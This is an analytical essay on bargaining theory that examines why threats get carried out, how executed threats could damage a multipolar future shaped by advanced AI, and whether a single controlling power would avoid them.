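# Threat-resistant bargaining and the case for a single controller

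## What a threat is and why some threats are carried out

In bargaining theory, a threat is a commitment to harm another party, at some loss to oneself, unless that party concedes. For example, a gang might vow to burn down a shop unless the owner pays, or a government might vow to answer a small incursion with a ruinous war. The party making the threat is the threatener, and the party receiving it is the target. Extortion means gaining concessions by threats. Lawyers use the word more narrowly. Shavell, who writes on the law and economics of threats, separates extortion (threats of future injury to a person or their property) from blackmail (threats to expose information) and robbery (threats of immediate physical harm). The broad sense used in bargaining theory covers all three.

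A successful threat requires little of the threatener, because the target gives in and nothing further happens. The damage comes from executed threats, which the threatener carries out after the target refuses, leaving both sides worse off than if the threatener had let the matter drop. Threats involving shops or compromising photographs can do only limited damage. Among very powerful agents, the damage may have no such limit, because the obvious threat is whatever the target most wants to avoid, and an agent with enough resources could create a great deal of it.

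In a multipolar future, several independent agents with different goals hold lasting power and can threaten one another. The alternative is a singleton, a term that Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Because a singleton has no rival to threaten it, the danger that threats will be carried out can serve as an argument for having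 one.

### Threats, trades and warnings

Suppose Alice and Bob sell in the same local market and Alice wants Bob to leave. She could offer him money to go. That is a trade, and if Bob declines, he is where he was before. She could also tell him that she will cut her prices if he stays, when a price cut would clearly be her most profitable response. That is a warning, because she is only telling him what she would do anyway. Or she could announce that unless he leaves, she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business, which she has no other reason to run. That is a threat, because if Bob refuses and Alice goes ahead, she loses money only to make him worse off. The advertisement example comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026).

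The distinction between a warning and a threat comes from the economist Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would prefer not to shoot.

A threat is harder to distinguish from a trade because, as the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, the payoffs have the same structure. Once a threat has been made, both parties gain if the target complies and the threatener holds off, just as both gain from a sale. The distinction depends on the default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it had simply pursued its own interests. A trade makes both parties better off than the default, while extortion makes the target worse off. The essay concedes that this distinction is vague. A law that punishes people for failing to help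 in an emergency technically extorts an egoist who would by default have walked past, yet most people regard such laws as legitimate.

### A worked example

For example, suppose the target gives the threatener 4 units by conceding. If the threatener carries out the threat, it loses 1 unit and the target loses 10.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | +4 | −4 |
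| Threat, refusal, execution | −1 | −10 |

Let q be the chance that the target refuses, and assume that the threatener always follows through. The threatener then gains 4 with probability 1 − q and loses 1 with probability q, so the threat pays when

4(1 − q) − q > 0,

which holds whenever q is below 0.8. A threatener could meet refusal three times out of four and still come out ahead.

At q = 0.3 the threatener expects to gain 2.5. The target expects to lose 5.8, of which 2.8 is concessions (4 × 0.7) and 3 is executed harm (10 × 0.3). The concessions only transfer resources, so the pair's expected net loss is 3.3, which is the executed harm plus what the threatener spends on inflicting it. The target's loss of 10 does not appear in the condition for the threat to benefit the threatener. It matters to the threatener only through its effect on q, so a threatener indifferent to the target's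 welfare has no other reason to keep the harm small.

Schelling derived a condition of the same form and used it to ask how large a threat should be. Unlike a promise, a threat burdens its maker only when it fails, so an oversized threat seems to have no downside as long as nothing goes wrong. But the threatener may misjudge what the target values, or the message may not get through. One remedy is to threaten only a chance of punishment. In the example, the target would rather concede 4 than face anything above a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. If the threatener commits to a probability just over 0.4, and if the 30 per cent who refuse are people whom no threat would move, expected executed harm falls from 3 to about 1.2. The threatener's own expected gain rises a little, to almost 2.7. These results depend heavily on the second condition. If a milder threat provokes more refusals, the threatener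 has a reason to keep it severe.

### The problem of being believed

All of this assumed that the threatener follows through. But once the target has refused, the threatener loses 1 by following through and nothing by walking away, and a target who sees this will refuse. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, models this as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Threats are inherently implausible because punishing hurts the threatener too, and Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg's example of the last was Hitler, who he said had the advantage of being irrational.

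The method that matters most for what follows is binding oneself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates it with a buyer who values a house at $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. Giving up some of his freedom improves the buyer's position, unless the seller can find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.

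A threatener never wants to carry out the threat but may want to be unable to back down, because if the target believes the threat, it should never have to be carried out. It is therefore puzzling that some threats are carried out, since a sensible target concedes if the commitment is credible, and a sensible threatener doesn't make the threat if it isn't.

### How rational agents get there anyway

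In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) posed the same puzzle about wars, asking why rational states ever fight when a peaceful deal would leave both better off. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, at a cost of $20 to each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer every division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B, provided neither likes gambling for its own sake. The costs of conflict create this room for a deal.

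Part of Fearon's answer is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They could in principle share what they know, but each gains by overstating its strength or resolve, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that some bluster from St Petersburg was certain. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing than words, but often they convince because they raise the risk of war.

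A threatener who cannot tell how stubborn the target is faces what Powell (2006) calls a risk-return trade-off. Suppose, in the worked example, that demanding 6 units instead of 4 raises the chance of refusal from 0.3 to 0.4. The threatener's expected gain rises from 2.5 to 3.2, and the expected harm from carrying out the threat rises from 3 to 4. A rational threatener therefore demands 6. Threats can be carried out even when no one makes a mistake, as a foreseeable result of asking for more.

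Fearon's other explanation is that the parties may not trust each other to keep a deal. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but if each would most like to shoot the other in the back, neither can rely on a truce without a sheriff. Likewise, a rising state cannot commit itself to restraint towards its neighbours once it is strong, so a declining neighbour may attack now, even though both would prefer some settlement to war. Extortion raises a similar problem, because a target who expects a new demand after every payment has less reason to make the first payment.

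Timing can produce the same result. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, which binds them to incompatible positions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case in which two AIs contest a resource and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of it. Verifying what the other side has locked in takes time, and both commit during the delay. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

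This can happen without either AI being foolish. Suppose a clash leaves both with nothing, and either could safely have asked for 40 per cent. An agent expects to do better by demanding 60 if it thinks the chance that its rival will also lock in 60 is below one third, because at one third its expected share is 60 × ⅔ = 40. If both agents put that chance at one in five, both will demand 60 and get nothing. Human bargainers can often still back down, at a loss. In a formal model that Dutta (2024) built on Schelling's essay, the parties either agree at once on compatible demands or make incompatible ones, which lead to delay and concessions that leave them worse off.

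Finally, a threatener may carry out a threat to make later threats credible. The essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers an extortionist with twenty targets, one of whom resists. Burning down that target's shop shows the other nineteen that the threat is real. With the payoffs of the worked example, this would lose the threatener 1 unit and protect up to 76 units of concessions, so the threatener might even welcome a single refusal. States reason similarly when they fight over something of little value to protect a reputation for resolve. Fearon notes that weak states also fight wars they expect to lose so that others will think them hard to subjugate.

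Schelling thought the interval between the target's refusal and the execution of the threat was important. The threat has already failed, so the threatener's only remaining reason to carry it out is the commitment to do so. Both sides would now like to undo that commitment, but they disagree about how because each way out favours one of them. A threatener who had left an obvious way out would have been less believable in the first place.

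### Commitments that others can check

A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to think the agent will keep it, and verification means checking this directly instead of inferring it from reputation or bluster. People and governments have only crude ways to do this. Schelling mentioned a negotiator who cannot change his instructions, which the other side can see. AI agents might do this far more precisely. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could hand a negotiation to a subagent bound to instructions that the other party can audit.

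Game theorists study a purer form, the program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before acting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes an early result about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players submit the same program, one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else.

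It is much less clear whom readable code would help when threats are involved. A target could use it to prove that it will refuse to give in, which leaves a threatener who reads the proof with nothing to gain by threatening. But a threatener could also use it to prove that it will punish refusal, and then the target does better to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for agents who can simulate each other perfectly. If an AI can predict a human perfectly but the human can't see how the AI works, the AI can verify the human's commitments but not the reverse, and some have argued that this favours the human. Both sides also have a reason to commit quickly, since the advantage tends to go to whoever commits first.

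Programs can still clash when they can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two people whose AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. Each person suspects that the other's program will insist on its favourite slot against most opponents but give way to a program that never gives way. If the suspicion is strong enough, the best program to submit is one that never gives way. Both people submit such a program, and the two programs fail to agree even though each can read the other in full.

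## The argument that threats favour a single controller

The argument that leads from threats to a singleton has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a multipolar future, powerful agents with clashing values will be able to threaten one another.
2. They will carry out some of those threats.
3. Executed threats can destroy much of the value the future could have held.
4. A singleton has no rivals able to threaten it.
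5. So, in this respect, a future with a singleton is better than a multipolar one.

The numbered form is a reconstruction from several works, and the first three premises come mainly from two writers who do not draw the conclusion. The clearest statement of the last step is in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Clifton considers the world after the arrival of AI that changes it as much as agriculture or industry did. For avoiding failures of cooperation, Clifton writes, it is "prima facie preferable" that one dominant actor emerge rather than several, because conflict becomes less likely once that actor dominates. Clifton counts extortion and the execution of threats among these failures, so the conclusion applies to threats as well as to war and other destructive conflict. Clifton immediately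 adds that international relations scholars have compared the safety of different distributions of power, and that their work suggests the matter is less simple. Clifton lists as an open question which distribution is least likely to produce a catastrophe.

Bostrom, who introduced the term singleton, gives four reasons for wanting a good one. It could prevent arms races, prevent a race to settle space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared, stop one group from using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess the rest, and steer evolution away from dystopian outcomes. These problems all arise because independent powers fail to coordinate. Bostrom doesn't list extortion, but executed threats are the same sort of problem and could easily be added.

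### What threats do to trade

The first three premises come from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run effects of advanced AI. They ask whether humanity, if it survives, will get close to the best future open to it. They doubt that most people will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. (A reader who does not believe in a correct view can substitute the one they would reach after ideal reflection.) They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation of a familiar kind, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable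 than people, could help by finding such deals, reducing the time and effort needed to negotiate them, and making contracts that nobody could break.

But unbreakable commitments would make threats more believable too. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. She could also threaten to destroy something he values, or to withhold something she could easily provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about those threats, because Alice can generally get more leverage with the same resources by threatening to create something Bob abhors.

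For Premise 1 to hold, therefore, there must be several powerful agents, and the threatener must be able to produce the harm with few resources and not mind it much. In the earlier worked example, the threatener lost 1 unit by following through, and the threat was worth making if the chance of refusal was below 80 per cent. If the threatener also disliked the harm, and so lost 6 units by following through, the threat would be worth making only if that chance was below 40 per cent. Agents who share most of their values have little to threaten each other with in this way, and the danger is greatest where one side is indifferent to what horrifies the other.

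### Concessions and executed harm

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and that extortion could still cost them most of their resources. Suppose a scrupulous group starts with 30 per cent of all resources and gives up a tenth of what it has left each time someone threatens it. After ten threats it has about 35 per cent of its original holding, and almost 20 per cent of the world's resources have passed to the people who threatened it. If they spend those resources on nothing worthwhile, the future has lost that share of its potential.

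It isn't clear that scrupulous agents are easier to exploit. Agents who refuse to make threats can also refuse to give in to them, and a group with firm principles might hold out more easily than most. Such a group may be vulnerable more because of what it cares about. An egoist can be threatened only with harm to their person or property, whereas someone who cares about the suffering of any animal anywhere can be threatened in far more ways. That person may also have no comparable threat to make in return, because the egoist does not care about distant animals and harming them would violate the person's own principles.

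A target that concedes to threats can lose only the resources it holds, and the new owner may do some good with them. The harm from executed threats has no such limit. A policy that reduces one loss can increase the other, because a target that always refuses keeps its resources but risks harm that conceding would have prevented.

Whatever its values, a singleton would prevent the harm done by carrying out threats, as long as that harm came only from threats between rivals. It would prevent the loss of resources only if it spent them well. If the singleton did not share the scrupulous group's values, the group might control no resources at all, and so have none to lose to extortion.

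### How much harm a small share of resources can do

Premise 3 depends on how much harm an executed threat does for the resources that go into it. Let f be the share of all resources that agents spend on executing threats. Let w be the harm done by a unit spent this way, measured against the good that a unit does when someone spends it as well as possible. If a future in which everyone spends everything well is worth 1, executed threats do harm worth f × w. The same resources could have done good worth f, so what remains is

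1 − f − fw.

With f at 2 per cent, the results depend almost entirely on w:

| w | Harm done | Good forgone | Value of the future, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 20 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 2,000% | 2% | −1,902% |

At w = 1, executed threats reduce the future's value only slightly, and it would be odd to reorganise the world to avoid them. At w = 20, they destroy about two fifths of its value. The future changes from good to bad at w = 49, and at w = 1,000 it is far worse than an empty one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, gives a smaller example that fits the same formula. If executed threats take 1 per cent of resources and bads weigh the same as goods, even worst-case threats lower the future's value by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is certain to have negative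 value.

The value of w is the product of a moral factor and a practical one. The moral factor is how much a given quantity of suffering counts against the same quantity of happiness. The practical factor compares the resources an agent needs to produce the good thing with those it needs to produce the bad one. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness and takes a quarter of the resources to produce, w is 5 × 4 = 20. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill puts the moral factor between 4 and 10. For w to reach 1,000, goods would then have to take at least a hundred times as many resources to produce as bads. The practical factor is a guess about technologies that do not yet exist, and it might even be below 1.

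The table also overstates the value of the future, because it assumes that people spend everything else perfectly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future will be worth about 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible one, if humanity survives. Suppose the resources that do not go into threats achieve a tenth of what they could. With f still at 2 per cent, they produce 9.8 per cent of the best feasible value, and executed threats cancel all of it once w reaches 4.9. That is within MacAskill's range for the moral factor alone. His guess is an average over many possible futures, so the calculation is only illustrative. Still, someone who expects a mediocre future should worry about threats at much lower values of w than someone who expects a very good one.

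The variable f is the share of all resources that agents spend on carrying out threats, which is less than the share they commit to making them. If threateners commit a tenth of all resources to threats and targets refuse one time in five, f is 2 per cent. If targets refuse only one time in a hundred, f is 0.1 per cent, and at w = 20 the total loss falls from 42 per cent of the best future's value to about 2 per cent. But the concessions in the second case could be enormous.

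### When value has a limit

The formula treats value as linear, so twice the resources can do twice the good or twice the harm. But on many moral views value has a ceiling, and once a civilisation is large and good enough, extra galaxies add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these views bounded above. For several kinds of bounded view, they ask whether trade would produce a mostly-great future, which they define as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. They assume that executed threats take a small but meaningful share of resources.

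| Limit on good | How goods and bads combine | Prospects for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above | Jointly; bads do not weigh much more than goods | Likely |
| Bounded above | Jointly; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Bounded above | Separately; the limit on bad is as large as the limit on good, or larger | Unlikely; net value is at most zero |
| Bounded above | Separately; bad has no limit, or a far larger one than good | Unlikely; the future is probably net negative |
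| Unbounded | Bads do not weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| Unbounded | Bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

On a joint view, one subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling to the balance. On a separate view, one measures goods and bads on their own scales, each with its own limit, and then adds the results. Suppose that a thousandth of all resources, well spent, brings a civilisation close to the ceiling, and that the same amount spent on harm brings it close to a floor equally far below zero. Suppose also that people devote 98 per cent of resources to good ends and 2 per cent to executed threats, and that a unit of resources can do as much harm as good. On the joint view, the balance is hugely positive and the future is near the ceiling. On the separate view, the future contains nearly the maximum of good and nearly the maximum of bad, and the two cancel. Reducing executed threats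 from 2 per cent of resources to 1 per cent would then make almost no difference, because either amount is enough to come close to the floor.

The uncertainty about unbounded views has a different source, which is that groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes have little to trade, whether or not anyone makes threats. Trade works well only if some arrangement of the same resources satisfies more than one group, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is unlikely when the views are linear. They think that if society could prevent destructive threats altogether, trade would fail to deliver a mostly-great future only on the linear views. Most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, so they recommend trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice.

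Moorhouse and MacAskill do not consider a single controller an acceptable way of dealing with threats. When they discuss what might block a good future through trade, the first obstacle they add is concentration of power. If only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them will hold the correct moral view and bargain for it. They also disagree with the many readers of early drafts who, to their surprise, thought a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about. They argue that people who start with different values and reflect in different ways may reach very different views, even with superintelligent advice, and that some will not want to act on what they learn. MacAskill's introduction to the series names reducing the risk of concentrated human power as a promising area of work.

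### How likely such threats are

Moorhouse and MacAskill give no probability for premise 2. They argue that even a small risk matters if bads weigh heavily or take few resources to create, which is true but doesn't settle how large the risk is. MacAskill expects the creation of bads to be less common than missed opportunities to create goods. Partly for this reason, he suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on improving good futures generally deserves priority over work on preventing vast suffering. In his summary of the essay, he also warns that threats may be hard to prevent and could leave the future worse than nothing.

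Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an article on how many independent powerholders would produce the best future, roughly estimates a related danger. Some powerholders might be "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could. A destroyer might want ruin for its own sake, or might be reckless enough to extort the others by threatening to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe as we know it. Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that the proportion of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with each power of ten in between equally likely. On those figures, the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9 per cent among 10,000 powerholders and about 56 per cent among a million.

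Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone. The others would probably see the danger coming, and they could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. This is a reasonable answer to vacuum decay, but less reassuring about Alice. She would need no exotic physics to mistreat animals or digital minds on her own territory, and no secrecy either, because a threat works only if the target knows about it. The others would have to agree in advance on what nobody may do on their own territory, and be able to check that everyone complied.

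The public evidence is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not examined the subject in depth despite its importance, and their footnote on existing discussion cites just two works, one of them by Clifton. Some of the silence is deliberate, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, and researchers are therefore reluctant to spread their findings. As a result, an outsider cannot tell how much unpublished work exists. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thought them very unlikely or not worth attention. The neglect seems to extend beyond threats. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) argues that discussions of AI safety should pay much more attention to large-scale suffering, including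 suffering under AI whose values give little priority to preventing it.

### Whether one controller would escape threats

Premise 4 looks true by definition, since a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. But an institution that people build to be a singleton may not meet that definition. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that concentrating technological capability in one place creates a tempting target for outside attack and extortion. It also warns that ultimate power in one organisation encourages intense internal competition, which often favours the ruthless. A central power that outsiders can still extort is not yet a singleton, so the objection does not refute premise 4. It is, however, a reason not to support a central power on the assumption that it will be free of threats.

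Even a true singleton may contain people who threaten each other. Bostrom stresses that it could include an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton that is safe from rivals does not automatically protect its inhabitants from one another. It must also aim to protect them and decide which harms to forbid.

Much of the danger that a singleton is meant to remove could arise before any actor becomes dominant. Clifton's claim that one dominant actor lowers the chance of conflict applies only once that actor is dominant. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky if opponents have significant power of their own. A rival that expects to lose everything also has a reason to issue its gravest threats while it still can, just as Fearon's declining state attacks before its neighbour becomes too strong.

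Finally, the conclusion is only that a singleton is better in this respect. Unlike a badly run state, a bad singleton would have no neighbours that could take in its people, intervene or set a better example, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanent. Forethought's rough model of the trade-off includes, besides destroyers, a few people who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, a few "rivals" with incompatible ambitions, and a large majority who are content with a small part of space. If those who want a flourishing universe and the rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 of the population, a single controller chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting the best future. With 10,000 powerholders, the expected value is about 43 per cent of the best future's value, or 39 per cent after allowing for destroyers.

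By itself, that is a strong case for many powerholders. Forethought's models put the ideal number between 10,000 and a million, and the article's author guesses that the true optimum is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people likely to seize it. But the model that includes destroyers assigns zero value to any future with one. If a destroyer instead left a future about 4.6 times as bad as the best future is good, the expected value with 10,000 powerholders would fall to zero. If that future were any worse, a single random controller would have the higher expected value in the model, provided a controller who is not a destroyer does no great harm.

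## Committing to refuse threats

A threat is worth making only if the target is likely enough to concede, so a target can protect itself by making concession unlikely and letting potential threateners know it. In the worked example, the threat is no longer worth making once the chance of refusal reaches 0.8. Against a target known to refuse nine times in ten, a threatener expects to lose half a unit by threatening (a gain of 4 × 0.1 against a loss of 1 × 0.9) and nothing by keeping quiet, so it makes no threat and no harm follows.

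If a threatener gains g from a concession and loses c by carrying out the threat, refusal deters it once the probability of refusal exceeds g/(g + c). With g at 4, a refusal rate of 4 per cent is enough when c is 100, but a rate of about 98 per cent is needed when c is 0.1.

Below the threshold, more refusal only leads to more executed threats. If targets who used to refuse three times in ten start refusing seven times in ten, threats are still worth making, and the expected harm from executed threats rises from 3 to 7 per encounter. Once the refusal rate exceeds 0.8, this harm falls to zero. If many victims evade a ban on ransom payments, the ban could therefore do more harm than no ban, at least until threateners lower their demands or give up.

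### The threateners who do not listen

Some threateners will go ahead anyway, because they have not heard of the target's policy, do not believe it, or committed themselves to the threat before they learned of it. Suppose that 2 per cent of potential threateners always threaten and always follow through, while the rest threaten only when it pays. A target that always refuses suffers 10 units of harm from each of the stubborn 2 per cent, an average of 0.2 per potential threatener. A target that always concedes is threatened by every potential threatener and loses 4 units each time. The target loses less by refusing as long as stubborn threateners make up less than 40 per cent of potential threateners.

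That margin shrinks as the threatened harm grows:

| Harm if the threat is executed | Average loss from always refusing | Average loss from always conceding | Stubborn share at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 0.4% |

In the last row, refusal deters 98 threateners out of 100, but the target still loses five times as much as it would by giving in. The table makes giving in look better than it is, though, because it holds the demand at 4. A threatener who can inflict a loss of 1,000 on someone who always gives in has no reason to ask for so little. If demands rose in proportion to the harm, the break-even share would stay at 40 per cent in every row.

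Someone who cares only about the harm done when threats are carried out would still prefer every target to concede. When the threat is to torture animals or other third parties, they suffer that harm rather than the target.

### Reputation and binding commitments

A target that announces it will refuse threats has the same credibility problem as a threatener. Once a threat has been made, the target loses 4 by conceding and 10 by refusing, so others have little reason to believe it will refuse.

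One answer is that the target has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, examined this idea using a game devised by Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in, say, twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain can start a price war, which hurts both firms, or share the market. Common sense suggests fighting the first few entrants to deter the rest. But in the twentieth town there are no later entrants to deter, so the chain will share. The nineteenth entrant can see that a price war would not change what happens in the twentieth town, so it also expects the chain to share. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because, as Trockel (1986) explains, the formal analysis fails to confirm deterrence that seems plausible.

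A target that expects twenty threats in a row is in the same position as the chain. It will concede to the last threatener and, reasoning backward, to all the earlier ones.

Kreps and Wilson escaped the paradox by adding a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want. Suppose threateners think there is a slight chance that the target would rather suffer the harm than give in. An ordinary target that concedes even once reveals that it is ordinary, and later threateners will exploit it. If it refuses, they remain unsure. Refusing leaves it 6 units worse off than conceding, and each threat it prevents leaves it 4 units better off, so refusing is worthwhile if it prevents two later threats. Threateners who foresee this will leave the target alone while many rounds remain, even if they think it is probably ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*,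 reached a similar result for firms. A firm that faces several potential entrants can rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because doing so deters others.

A reputation for refusing threats deters only future threateners who know about it, and threateners can also build reputations for following through. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong argues that which side benefits from reputation depends on how many threateners and targets there are. A government that faces many would-be hostage-takers should resist even when it would suffer great losses, and none of the hostage-takers has other victims to impress by following through. When one extortionist faces many targets, the extortionist has the advantage. Armstrong finds the result hard to predict when there are many on both sides, as there presumably would be in a multipolar future. Several patterns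 could be stable, and a threatener may attack a known refuser for reasons unrelated to that refuser.

A target doesn't need a reputation if it can bind itself, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. It might give its assets to a trustee with orders never to pay, or run on code that threateners can read. Binding itself works even against the last threatener it will face. But the threatener must learn of the commitment in time. If it doesn't, the target has given up its chance to concede.

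### Refusing because it is rational

Some decision theorists think a rational agent would refuse a threat even in a single encounter, with no reputation at stake and no prior commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it starts. She can predict the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. The victim now receives the blackmail letter.

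Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent should judge an act by what it would cause. Paying costs the victim $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the victim pays. A follower of evidential decision theory, who judges an act by what it is evidence for, also pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she could foresee this. Both victims would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

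A follower of functional decision theory considers her decision procedure rather than the single act, because both her behaviour and the blackmailer's prediction of it depend on that procedure. If the procedure leads her to pay, the blackmailer sends the letter and she loses $1,000, but if it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and leaves her alone. She therefore refuses, even if she has already received a letter.

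The idea grew out of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent picks the best policy, meaning a complete plan for how to respond to whatever it might observe, and keeps to it whatever it does observe. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue from a designer's point of view that anyone building an agent that might face blackmail would do better to build one that refuses. Refusing is therefore the best policy, and an agent that acts on the best policy will refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, presents functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

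The blackmail result depends on very good prediction. Suppose the blackmailer is right with probability r, whichever kind of victim she faces. A refuser gets a letter only when she is wrong, and so loses $1,000,000 × (1 − r) on average, while a payer loses $1,000 × r. Refusing is better only if r is above about 99.9 per cent. If she is right 99 times in 100, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990, so even functional decision theory would recommend paying. In the worked example the two losses are closer in size, so an accuracy of just over 71 per cent is enough.

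The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the blackmail has already happened and can no longer be avoided. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. His example also requires a nearly infallible blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million attempts.

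The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they receive fewer letters. Schwarz accepts the second comparison as reasonable but points out that its result depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair and compare theories only where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz also argues that a proud victim who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and blackmailers will avoid him just as they avoid the functional decision theorist.

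Anthony DiGiovanni makes a similar point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). An agent that follows causal decision theory can commit in advance to resisting exploitation, so there is no clear reason to expect agents that follow the newer theories to end up with more resources. If so, deterrence depends less on the philosophical dispute than on whether threateners can tell that a target will refuse.

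### Telling threats from hard bargaining

A policy of refusing threats only works if the agent can tell threats from ordinary firm offers. A car dealer who won't go below a certain price is also giving the buyer an ultimatum, but a buyer who refused all such offers as extortion could end up without a car.

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong lists the conditions for a demand to count as extortion. The extorter must prefer the victim's surrender to every other outcome. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than backing down or never making the threat. The victim must end up worse off than the default, which is what happens when nobody makes a threat, whether it surrenders or suffers the harm. The worked example meets all these conditions, but only because its table states the default. In real disputes, the parties often disagree about what the default is.

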